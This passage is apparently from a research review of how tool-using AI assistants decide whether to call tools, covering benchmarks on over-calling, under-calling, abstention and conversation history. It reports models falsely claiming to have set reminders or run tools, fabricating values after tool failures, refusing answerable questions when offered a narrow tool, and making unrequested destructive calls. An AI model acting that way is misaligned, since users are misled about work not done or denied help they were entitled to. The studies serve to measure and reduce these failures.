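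Checking only the final state can also miss harm done along the way. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, point out that a model can delete a file, recreate it and get the same score as one that left it alone. They replayed logged leaderboard conversations and failed any in which the model repeated a write, such as posting the same message twice, or made a destructive call that nobody had requested. They count a call as destructive if it can't be undone or affects someone else, for example by erasing a file, sending a message or spending money.

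xLAM-2-8B fell from 77.0% to 62.5% on the base version, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and overtook it. The outcome score was otherwise fairly reliable, and the two rankings of the 11 downloadable models were almost identical.

The leaderboard's bigger weakness is that its scripted user can't answer questions. A model isn't penalized for asking on the incomplete turn, but if it asks again on the next turn instead of acting, the conversation fails. Liu and Han use 223 pairs of conversations to show how this distorts the ranking. The conversations in each pair differ only in whether one detail or function is missing. The score averages how often a model tries to change something when it has what it needs and how often it holds back when it doesn't. A model that always acts gets 50%, as does one that always asks.

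GPT-5.4 ranked first of seven models on this measure, with 80.7%, but sixth on the leaderboard's official score for the same incomplete conversations, with 32.7%. Qwen3.6-27B ranked first on the official score, with 58.7%, and fifth on the decision measure, with 77.1%. The top six models were within five points of each other on the decision measure, so their exact order is uncertain, but poor choices about when to act don't explain GPT-5.4's low official score.

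The researchers then added an instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act rather than ask. Its official scores rose by between 13.5 and 23.5 points, while its average on the pairs barely changed. On turns with a missing parameter, it tried to change something 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on this leaderboard by making it guess more.

When Kovalenko and Redchych replaced the script with a simple program that answers questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average. xLAM-2-8B asked almost no questions, and its score did not change. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers but did not improve, because it often failed to act on them.

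An outcome score is therefore more informative when the user can reply. The customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench uses a language model as the user. With GPT-5.4 in that role, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 87% of the retail tasks, Qwen3-8B 45% and xLAM-2-8B 5%. But the scores depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a separate run where each model also played its own user, xLAM-2-8B solved 30% and Qwen3-8B 11%.

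Asking for permission is a harder case. Kovalenko and Redchych found that, of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed, even when the user could answer. The low count is less alarming because the users had asked for the deletion or purchase themselves, often in full detail, and a person who has just ordered 150 shares may not want to be asked whether they are sure.

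Models do ask for permission when a written policy requires it. τ²-Bench's policy requires consent for every change to its database, although the benchmark's score doesn't check for it. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro obtained consent before at least 97% of their changes, as judged by GPT-5.4. Qwen3-14B did so for about 30%, and many of its unconfirmed changes were in conversations that the benchmark counted as passes. Labels alone seem to have much less effect. When Kovalenko and Redchych marked each tool as read-only or destructive but didn't tell the models to use the labels, none of the eight models they tested behaved measurably differently.

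### Training a model to ask which tool

A model may also need to ask when several tools seem to fit. If the library had one search for printed books and another for e-books, "Do you have *Emma*?" would match both. This problem is much bigger at large companies. *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) reports that 35% to 38% of requests in the software company SAP's logs bring up very similar tools. Most calls to tools with required details are missing at least one.

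The DiaFORGE method generates training dialogues that the assistant can't complete without asking questions. Each dialogue starts from one correct tool, and the program adds the five most similar tools in the catalogue. One language model plays an employee with a goal and a set of details. It opens with a vague request and reveals details only when the assistant asks. A second language model plays the assistant, which doesn't know which of the six tools is correct.

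In one example, a logistics manager asks for help with monitoring transport. The assistant asks which aspect, learns that the manager wants to review past actions, asks for two identification numbers, and then calls the tool. Automatic checks discard dialogues that end in the wrong call or go off topic. The researchers fine-tuned six models on 5,000 of these dialogues, with the assistant's private reasoning included.

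They tested the resulting models on 119 further tools. GPT-4o played the user, and human experts removed the few dialogues in which it made things up. A dialogue counted as correct only if the model's first call used the right tool with exactly the right details. The table also shows the number of wrong or surplus tools per dialogue that the model called at that point, and the share of dialogues that ended with no call.

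| Model | Correct first call | Wrong tools per dialogue | No call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nemotron 49B | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Nemotron 49B, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, tools described in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, built-in tool calling | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o often failed to call a tool when an optimised prompt described the tools, but it called far too many when it received them in OpenAI's built-in format. Fine-tuning made both failures rare in the downloadable models.

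Leaving the similar tools out of the training lowered Gemma's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.63 and raised its wrong calls from 0.03 to 0.18 per dialogue. Leaving out the automatic checks lowered accuracy even more, to 0.56.

The comparison favours the fine-tuned models somewhat, because the simulated users in the test behave like those in the training dialogues. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

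A more basic limit is that the correct tool is always among the candidates and every dialogue should end in a call. Hathidara and colleagues plan to add dialogues in which no tool fits. Until then, a library assistant trained this way would often practice asking for a title but never practice telling a visitor that it can't extend a loan.

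## Calling too often and calling too rarely

A model trained only on dialogues that end in a tool call is likely to call tools too often. Calling too rarely is harder to detect, because a fluent reply looks the same whether or not the model looked anything up.

### Calls for things the model can do alone

The clearest case of over-calling is a redundant call, made for something the model could have worked out itself. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured redundant calls using 1,319 grade-school math word problems and a Python interpreter, a tool that runs short programs. Each model first tried every problem eight times without the tool. A problem counted as easy for a model if it got at least half of those tries right, and as hard otherwise. The model then tried each problem eight more times with the option of using Python.

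The table gives the percentage of right answers and the average number of calls per problem, which can exceed one.

| Model | Easy: no tool | Easy: Python offered | Calls | Hard: no tool | Hard: Python offered | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models, average | 93.2 | 86.4 | 0.53 | 16.4 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 | 0.88 |
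| GLM-4.6 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 0.09 | 26.1 | 54.5 | 0.10 |
| Four models trained to solve maths with code, average | 93.2 | 89.9 | 1.42 | 18.3 | 29.1 | 1.57 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9 | 96.9 | 1.20 | 19.3 | 52.7 | 1.83 |
| Six other downloadable models, average | 95.8 | 81.3 | 0.86 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.56 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 0.58 |

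On average, the models called Python almost as often on problems they could already solve as on problems they couldn't. The leading models averaged 0.53 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one. Their accuracy rose by about 30 points on the hard problems and fell by about 7 on the easy ones. Zeng and colleagues think that needless calls clutter the text the model works from. Llama 3.2 3B lost 49 points on the easy problems. It also got every large square wrong with a calculator, so it probably has trouble using tools at all.

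The true gains and losses are smaller than those in the table, because the same eight tries determined both which problems counted as easy or hard and the scores without the tool. Suppose a model is right half the time on every problem, with or without Python. It would score about 61% on the problems sorted as easy and 31% on those sorted as hard, by luck alone. If it then made a fresh set of tries with a useless tool, it would score about 50% on both, which would look like a loss of 11 points on easy problems and a gain of 19 on hard ones.

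GLM-4.6's results show that something like this happened. The model gained 28 points on the hard problems while averaging 0.10 calls per problem. At most one try in ten included a call, so the calls can account for at most 10 of those points. Small losses on the easy problems, such as Qwen3-8B's 1.6 points, could be due to chance alone, but Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 51 points is too large for that.

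Zeng and colleagues also used 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The six leading models' scores fell from 91% to 67% on the problems that were easy for them and rose from 10% to 23% on the hard ones. These figures are rougher than the others because there were so few problems per model.

These results all come from models solving math problems one at a time with a code tool. Zeng and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to search engines, which, unlike a Python interpreter, can return outdated or off-topic pages.

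### Searching on, or searching for nothing

A model with a search engine can also over-call by searching again after it has found the answer, or by searching for an answer that doesn't exist. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,188 single questions, half of them unanswerable. They paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar subject and length, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

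Nine models answered every question twice, once without a tool and once with the option to search Wikipedia up to ten times. A language model judged the replies. On unanswerable questions, it marked a reply as correct if it admitted ignorance, pointed out the mistake in the question or asked what the user meant instead of giving a definite answer. The table gives the average percentage of correct replies.

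| Why there is no answer | Unanswerable example | Answerable: no search | Answerable: search | Unanswerable: no search | Unanswerable: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| The question rests on a mistake | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Something is missing | What is the capital of Georgia? | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
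| All questions | | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.3 points and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 7.0 points. If a wrong reply is equally bad on both kinds of question, and we ignore the resources searches use, offering search does more good than harm until about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. Few real services are likely to reach that share, so the finding supports choosing searches better rather than removing the search engine.

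More than half of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which abstained correctly on 61% of the unanswerable questions without search and on 28% with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. The models also missed the ambiguity in the third row in most cases even without a tool, so that weakness has little to do with search. Searching can't show whether a user means the country or the American state.

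Whether a model abstains correctly seems to depend heavily on the pages its search returns. For six of the models, Xie and colleagues used a language model to sort the retrieved documents into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. The models abstained correctly on only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every document appeared to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when every document indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents were of the second kind, because people mostly write down what they know. The two groups contain different questions, though, and a question whose lack of an answer is well documented may be easier to recognise as unanswerable whatever the search returns.

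To count surplus searches, the researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly, removed its searches one by one, starting with the last, and made it answer with what was left. On average, the six models had made 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of 70%. The excess includes any first search that the model didn't need, as well as searches made after the answer was found. The minimum is known only in hindsight, like the optimum in the work of Wu and colleagues, and a model in the middle of a search can't know that its current answer is already correct.

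When Xie and colleagues told the six models that they could decline to answer, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstention to the prompt raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

### Tools that do not fit the question

A model may also call a tool that has no bearing on the question. For example, the library assistant might look up the opening hours when asked to explain the Dewey Decimal System. Zeng and colleagues report results from a part of the Berkeley leaderboard where every available tool is irrelevant to the request. On average, the leading models correctly made no call on 80.2% of these requests, and the downloadable models on 62.5%.

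The scoring accepts any reply without a call, so "The Dewey system shelves books by subject" and "I can only help with opening hours and catalogue searches" both pass. The second reply doesn't help the visitor, and a different experiment shows that some models give such replies very often.

### When merely offering a tool does harm

*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests whether giving a model a tool it doesn't need stops it from answering a question it could otherwise answer. The paper covers ten subjects, with one tool and 50 pairs of questions for each. Only one question in each pair needs the tool. The weather tool looks up current conditions, so "What is the current weather in Paris?" needs it and "Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?" doesn't.

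Six models answered the question that didn't need the tool, first with no tool and then with the subject's tool available. The wording was the same both times, and the prompt included no instruction to use or avoid the tool. A judge model checked whether each reply contained the correct answer.

The models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without a tool, but only 63.5% when the unneeded tool was available. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a short instruction added. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show how often each model called the tool on the questions that needed it, before and after the instruction was added.

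| Model | Right, no tool | Right, tool offered | Called the unneeded tool | Right, tool offered and instruction | Needed calls, before | Needed calls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 72.4 |
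| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |

Some models lose right answers even when they don't call the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 380 of its 497 right answers when the tool was available, but it called the tool on only 39 questions, so it lost at least 341 answers without a call. In one case, the model correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available.

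Over-calling probably does account for much of Llama 3.3 70B's loss, because the model called the unneeded tool on three questions in four and got most of those wrong. Grok 4.1 Fast called it on 16% of questions but still answered every question correctly. The strongest Gemini model lost a third of its answers while a much smaller OpenAI model lost almost none, so capability doesn't predict the effect.

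Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may discuss. Consistent with this, the typical model's performance dropped most when the tool was most closely related to the question, for example when it could evaluate definite integrals and the question asked for an indefinite one.

The researchers added a four-sentence instruction saying that tools are optional, that they don't restrict the questions a model may answer, and that the model should use its own knowledge when the tool doesn't fit. With this instruction, the average across the six models rose from 63.5% to 88.0%. The recovery fits their explanation, but an instruction to answer directly would probably help whatever the cause.

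The instruction made some models less accurate on questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B had almost nothing to gain from it, and on those questions its call rate fell by 22 points and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the tool as often as before on those questions, but its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, however, improved from 35.0% to 87.2%. A developer would therefore have to test the instruction on the particular model, using both questions that need the tool and questions that don't.

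The test used one tool at a time and ran each question once, so it can't show how a model with dozens of tools would behave. Still, the loss is large enough to matter for a service like the library's, where an assistant with two narrow tools might refuse to explain the Dewey system even though the same model would explain it well without tools.

### Replying from memory

Under-calling is harder to measure than over-calling, because finding out what a skipped call would have added requires forcing the model to make it. Zeng and colleagues did not test forced calls, but their figures suggest that models do skip useful ones. On the hard grade-school problems, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls, so at least four tries in five had none, and it got 17% right. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.88 calls on its own hard problems and got 63% right. GPT-5.2 clearly needed help with these problems, but it is less clear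 that Python would have provided it, since a model can set up a problem wrongly in code as easily as in prose.

The researchers also ran each problem 1,024 times without tools to measure how reliably a model could solve it. Qwen3-8B often made no tool call on problems it got right in fewer than a fifth of those runs. Zeng and colleagues think the model wrongly treated these problems as already solved.

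The test by Xie and colleagues gives an idea of how much factual accuracy a model loses when it never searches. The nine models answered 55.5% of the answerable questions correctly without search and 68.8% with it. The smaller models lost the most. Llama 3.2 3B answered 43% correctly without search and 64% with it.

Facts that change, such as the library's hours, are a harder problem because the model has learned an answer and has no obvious sign that it is out of date. Tests built from stable facts can't detect this problem. When Xie and colleagues replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on the answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. Their questions evidently don't depend on recent events, so the 13-point gain from search includes little of its value for keeping answers current.

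A call doesn't guarantee a current answer either. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool and then returned data it couldn't use. In one version, the result was out of date or marked the value as unavailable. Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 16 of 86 replies to such results, for example by presenting the value without a warning.

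### Claiming a call that never happened

When the user wants something done, the model can skip the tool call and, worse, report that it made it. *ToolCritic* (2025), a paper on detecting tool errors in dialogue, gives a hand-written example with two turns. A user has a class at seven and asks for an alarm. The assistant asks whether 6:30 is right, and the user replies "Yes". The assistant then says the alarm is set, without having called the alarm tool.

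In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," to measure how often models do this. They tested four small downloadable models and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, first with no tools and then with various tools that could act later. Each test was a single request with a sentence or two of context.

With no tools, 45.9% of the small models' replies misled the user. In 37.2%, the model promised something it could not do, such as sending a reminder the next day. In the other 8.7%, it claimed to have already done such a thing. GPT-6.1 Sol misled the user in 4.4% of replies, and it never claimed to have completed an action in its 5,860 replies across all the set-ups.

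A model can under-call only when it has a suitable tool, so none of these failures is under-calling. The model had no tool to call and should have declined, as the library assistant should when asked to extend a loan. With a scheduler, misleading replies fell to 14.8%, but the small models still failed to call it for 7.6% of the promises that depended on it. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to make the needed scheduler call for only 1.2% of its promises. With a memory tool, the model claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a preference when it had made no call to save it.

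GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies in the study, including its own. Human labellers were more lenient than the judge on a sample of the small models' replies, and after correcting for that, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate without tools at 31.5% or more. About half of the requests came from templates. On commands that people had given to voice assistants, the rate was 26%.

The researchers tried three remedies, which did quite different things.

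1. They told the model the facts of its situation, for instance that it runs only when the user writes. Without tools, misleading replies fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. With a scheduler, nothing changed.
2. They added rules, such as never promising an action without scheduling it. Failures fell by 40.6 points without tools but by only 4.4 with the scheduler, where the models also refused 8.8 points more of the requests that they could have carried out.
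3. They checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. Failures fell by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with the scheduler, and refusals barely rose.

The third remedy worked best, but it only changes the wording of the reply. The user learns that no reminder exists and still has to set one. None of the three remedies made the models call the scheduler reliably.

Some false claims come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The agents reported a tool's result without having run a tool in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and one small Qwen model, and in up to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B, which had the highest rate.

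Unlike the normal loop, Gurram's software did not stop the model after a call. A model could write a request for the weather in Mumbai and then write a final answer with an invented temperature. Because the software checked for a final answer first, it ended the run without sending the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model ran no tool.

These models tried to make the call, so their high rates don't show that they would call too rarely in a well-built product. Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% when Gurram used the model's built-in format for calls. Developers who write their own loop should make sure it stops at the call.

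A related fault appears when the model calls a tool and the tool fails. In the study by Sethi and colleagues, each question required an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance, which it never did. They counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's result didn't support, or refused to answer and gave a false reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of 688 questions.

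The model never gave a dishonest reply when the tool's result carried an error status, but 45.3% of its replies were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the tool had blacked out the value. Requiring the model to first write whether the retrieval had worked, and then answer, cut the overall rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%. The dishonest replies give the user a made-up value that seems to come from a database, as a skipped call does, but they aren't under-calling because the model made the right call.

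### Who notices, and what it costs

How bad a mistake is depends on when the user finds out and whether there is still time to fix it. Here are some mistakes the library assistant might make if it also had a tool for renewing loans.

| Mistake | When the visitor finds out | Cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the catalogue to explain the Dewey system | At once, as a short wait | Time and fees, and sometimes a worse reply | None needed, since a search changes nothing |
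| Renews a book when asked only whether it is renewable | At once, if the reply mentions it | One renewal used up | Cancel it, if the system allows that |
| Refuses to explain the Dewey system because it has only library tools | At once | The visitor has to look elsewhere | Ask again or ask a librarian |
| Answers "We close at six" from old data | At the library, or never | An evening lost | None afterwards |
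| Replies "Done, you have two more weeks" without a call | When the fine arrives | The fine | Renew, but only before the due date |

Most over-calling does little harm because most tools only look things up. If each call subtracts 0.05 from a score in which a right reply earns 1, twenty needless searches do as much damage as one spoiled reply. This calculation leaves out the replies that a search itself spoils, and it doesn't apply to tools that spend money or send messages, where one unwanted call may be impossible to undo.

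Under-calling is usually less visible than over-calling. When a model falsely says "Done", the user has no reason to check, so the mistake lasts until its consequences appear. In Gurram's study, three people marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect. They had a description of each task but no record of the true values, which puts them in much the same position as a real user. In eight of the runs, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and a majority of the three accepted it.

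Automatic scoring can also miss skipped tool calls. In the same study, a scorer that looked for words from the task description passed 63.4% of the runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash. A program that checked the calls and the values passed 5.6% of the same runs, because the model had run no tool in 94% of them.

In multi-turn dialogue, a judge can give a high quality score to a model that leaves many requests unfulfilled. In *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), nine models talked to a simulated user who started with a vague request and then made two follow-up requests. One judge scored the quality of each dialogue on several measures, including how sparingly the model called tools. Another decided whether each request had been fulfilled. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls, 3.6 per dialogue, and had the highest quality score, 0.817 out of 1, but it fulfilled 56.3% of the requests, the second-lowest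 share of the nine. Claude Opus 4.8 had a nearly identical quality score, 0.809, and fulfilled 69.6%.

In one dialogue, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 for quality but fulfilled none of the three requests. Few calls and many failures don't prove that the missing calls caused the failures. But a developer who chose by quality score would have picked the model that left more users' requests unfulfilled.

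Developers, unlike users, can see the log of calls. A program can compare a reply with the log and catch a false claim in a single turn, such as "reminder set" when the log is empty. Tang and colleagues built their checker on this idea. The comparison can't catch an outdated answer from memory, such as an old closing time, because the log shows no call, just as it does when the assistant correctly explains the Dewey system. Only someone who knows today's closing time can tell that the reply is wrong.

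## How earlier turns affect the next call

A model reads the earlier turns of a conversation along with the latest message, and they can change whether it should call a tool. Suppose a visitor asks a library's assistant on Tuesday when it closes, and the assistant looks it up and replies "eight o'clock". If the visitor then asks "You said eight o'clock, right?", the assistant can answer without another call. If they reopen the chat on Thursday and ask "Are you open until eight?", the assistant should check again, because the earlier result was for Tuesday. If they ask "And Saturday?", the assistant needs the previous turn to know that the question is about opening hours. If they move on to the Dewey system, the hours no longer matter. The model may also imitate the assistant's earlier calls, answers and refusals.

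A bad reply to a follow-up can have several causes. Suppose a visitor says they work until noon and then asks, "And Saturday?"

| Fault | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Poor decision | Replies "Eight o'clock as well" without a lookup |
| Poor query | Looks up the wrong date |
| Lost constraint | Finds that the library is open from 9:00 to 13:00 and suggests coming at ten |
| Misread result | Finds the same hours and says that the library closes at nine |

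Of the four faults, only the poor decision is a mistake about whether to call a tool. A score for the whole reply combines all four, so a study's results depend heavily on what it measured.

### Results that go out of date

In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 multi-turn conversations in which an earlier tool result is enough to answer the last question if it is still accurate. Some are about regulations or archive records, which hardly change, and others are about share prices or auctions, which can change in seconds. Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question.

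At least five people judged whether the assistant should call a tool or answer directly in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people had a clear preference, just over half of the total. They scored a model by averaging two rates: how often it called a tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always calls a tool scores 50%, as does one that guesses.

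Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%, as expected, since the three versions of a conversation then look identical. When every message carried a timestamp, no model reached 65%, even though these were cases that people found clear. Some errors were needless calls, such as looking up the radius of the Earth again, and others were replies based on old data.

The result of a failed action can also become outdated. In some of the conversations, an action fails and the user later asks for it again. If a flight was full an hour ago, a model that relies on the earlier result will refuse without checking whether a seat has opened up.

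The researchers recorded only whether the model attempted a call, so the test measures only the decision to call. A good decision doesn't guarantee a good reply, however. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) covers service conversations that a user resumes after the date of a scheduled event has passed. Across 940 responses from five model set-ups, the agents reliably checked the clock when the prompt left out the date, but they often still described the past event as upcoming.

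### Earlier turns as examples

Xie and colleagues, who found that offering search makes models less willing to decline unanswerable questions, also tested whether earlier questions have an effect. They gave one 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. The earlier questions were all answerable, all unanswerable or a random mix.

GPT-4o-mini with search abstained correctly on 47.6% of single unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly as the conversation grew when the earlier questions were also unanswerable. The rate fell after a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and fell most after answerable ones. The model seems to continue whatever it has been doing, but the experiment can't show whether it imitates its earlier searches, its confident answers, or both, because an answerable history contains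 both and the judge scored only the final reply.

The researchers also measured cost per correct reply, in units of one generated token:

cost per correct reply = (tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches) ÷ correct replies

On single questions, the figure for GPT-4o-mini was 176 without search and 828 with it. In conversations, the figure rose with length, whatever the kind of history. Xie and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect, in which search habits from earlier turns carry over. Part of the rise probably comes from the model rereading the conversation at each turn rather than from extra searches. In the formula for this figure, 4,000 tokens of earlier questions and results count as much as two searches.

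If models simply copied the previous turn, one tool call should make another more likely. Paturi and colleagues tested this with the paired questions they had used to show that models give fewer right answers when merely offered a tool they don't need. They added a condition in which the conversation already contained the question that needed the tool, the model's call, the result and the model's answer. For example, the model looked up the weather in Paris and was then asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

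The table compares offering an unneeded tool with no history and offering the same tool after an earlier call. "Regained" counts questions that a model answered correctly without the tool, incorrectly when the tool was offered with no history, and correctly again after the earlier call. "Newly lost" counts questions that a model answered correctly both without the tool and when it was offered with no history, but incorrectly after the earlier call.

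| Model | Right, no history (%) | Right, after a call (%) | Regained | Newly lost | Unneeded calls, no history (%) | Unneeded calls, after a call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 39.0 | 99 | 21 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 56.0 | 64 | 81 | 19.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 63.2 | 74 | 86 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 94.4 | 8 | 9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
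| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0 | 4 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 65.2 | 165 | 31 | 76.0 | 53.0 |

All six models made fewer unneeded calls after a needed one, the opposite of what copying would produce. Perhaps an example of proper use makes the tool's purpose clearer.

The models regained 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool appeared, but they newly lost 232 others. Each question ran only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro regained 74 answers and newly lost 86, a pattern that randomness in its answers could produce without any effect of history. For Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the gains outnumber the losses by too much for randomness alone to explain.

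Paturi and colleagues recorded calls and correct answers separately, so they could tell needless calls from needless refusals. They could not test how well the models write queries, because the correct reply never required one. They also tested only one kind of history, a single successful call on a related subject.

The evidence that models copy earlier calls is better when those calls were wrong. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) inserted misleading history before the latest request in customer-service dialogues from an airline and a shop, without changing what the assistant should do next. In one example, the assistant has to update a reservation, and the inserted history contains a failed call with the input name "paymentId". The tool's description gives the name as "payment_id", but a model may copy the wrong one.

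With the misleading history, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, failed on 32.1% of the decisions it had made correctly with the original history. The failure rate was 29.4% when the right decision was to call a tool and 40.5% when it was to reply in words. When the inserted call had used the right tool on the wrong target, such as another customer's booking, the model copied the wrong target in 34.8% of cases.

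The researchers separately scored the decision to call a tool, the choice of tool and the details of the call. When the conversation history was misleading, the model picked the right tool on 90% of the turns that needed one, but it got every detail right in only 65% of those calls. On turns that needed a reply in words, it wrongly called a tool 64% of the time.

The table also includes larger models. The score is the average of two rates: how often the model made exactly the right call when it needed one, and how often it made no call when it needed none. In the last column, a short summary of the reliable facts replaces the history.

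| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2 | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9 | 84.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 71.7 | 87.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9 | 58.3 | 66.1 |

Every model did better with the summary than with the original dialogue, so even an ordinary history seems to make the task harder. But the comparison favors the summary, because another model had already picked out the relevant facts and the researchers rejected any summary that left out something the decision depended on.

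### Follow-ups that need the history

A follow-up message like "And Saturday?" makes a poor search query because its meaning depends on earlier turns. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a system searches with the last message or the whole dialogue. They used conversations between pairs of people in which one person could consult Wikipedia, and trained a small model to write that person's next message. The system retrieved five passages at every turn, so the comparison isolates the effect of the query from the decision whether to search.

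One of the paper's measures, Knowledge F1, is the word overlap between the model's reply and the passage the person had used. On familiar topics it was 17.7 without retrieval, 22.3 when the system searched with only the last message, and 26.0 when it searched with the whole dialogue. Ignoring the earlier turns lost nearly half of the gain from retrieval. Overlap with the person's own reply changed much less; it was 21.0, 21.1 and 22.5 in the same three conditions. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a good reply can use other words or other facts.

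When the topic changes, searching with the whole dialogue may return results about the old topic. Shuster and colleagues therefore also tried retrieving separately for the last message and for the earlier turns, then combining the results. The version with the best Knowledge F1 scored 28.0, up from 26.0, while the overlap with the person's reply fell from 22.5 to 22.2.

A current model reads the whole conversation and writes its own query, so it can turn "And Saturday?" into a date, but it can still lose a detail from the conversation. Shim, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *ToolDial*. They had GPT-4o write 11,111 dialogues with an average of nine turns. In some, the user can't supply a detail and the assistant has to find another tool that can. At each point, the tested model had to name the next move, such as asking the user or making a call. In a separate task, it had to name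 the tool and list the details the user had given so far.

GPT-4o chose the right move 63.7% of the time and got the tool and details right 67.8% of the time. A small Llama model fine-tuned on these dialogues scored 91.0% and 72.2%. Fine-tuning made the Llama model's choice of move fairly reliable, but the model still often lost track of details, especially in longer dialogues.

The fine-tuned model got everything right after 77.1% of user messages, but it got every step right in only 28.3% of dialogues. Dialogues had about four and a half user messages on average, so if the model had an independent 77.1% chance of success on each one, it would get every step right in about 31% of dialogues. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore exists because each dialogue has several messages, and the model can make an error on any of them.

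### When mistakes stay in the conversation

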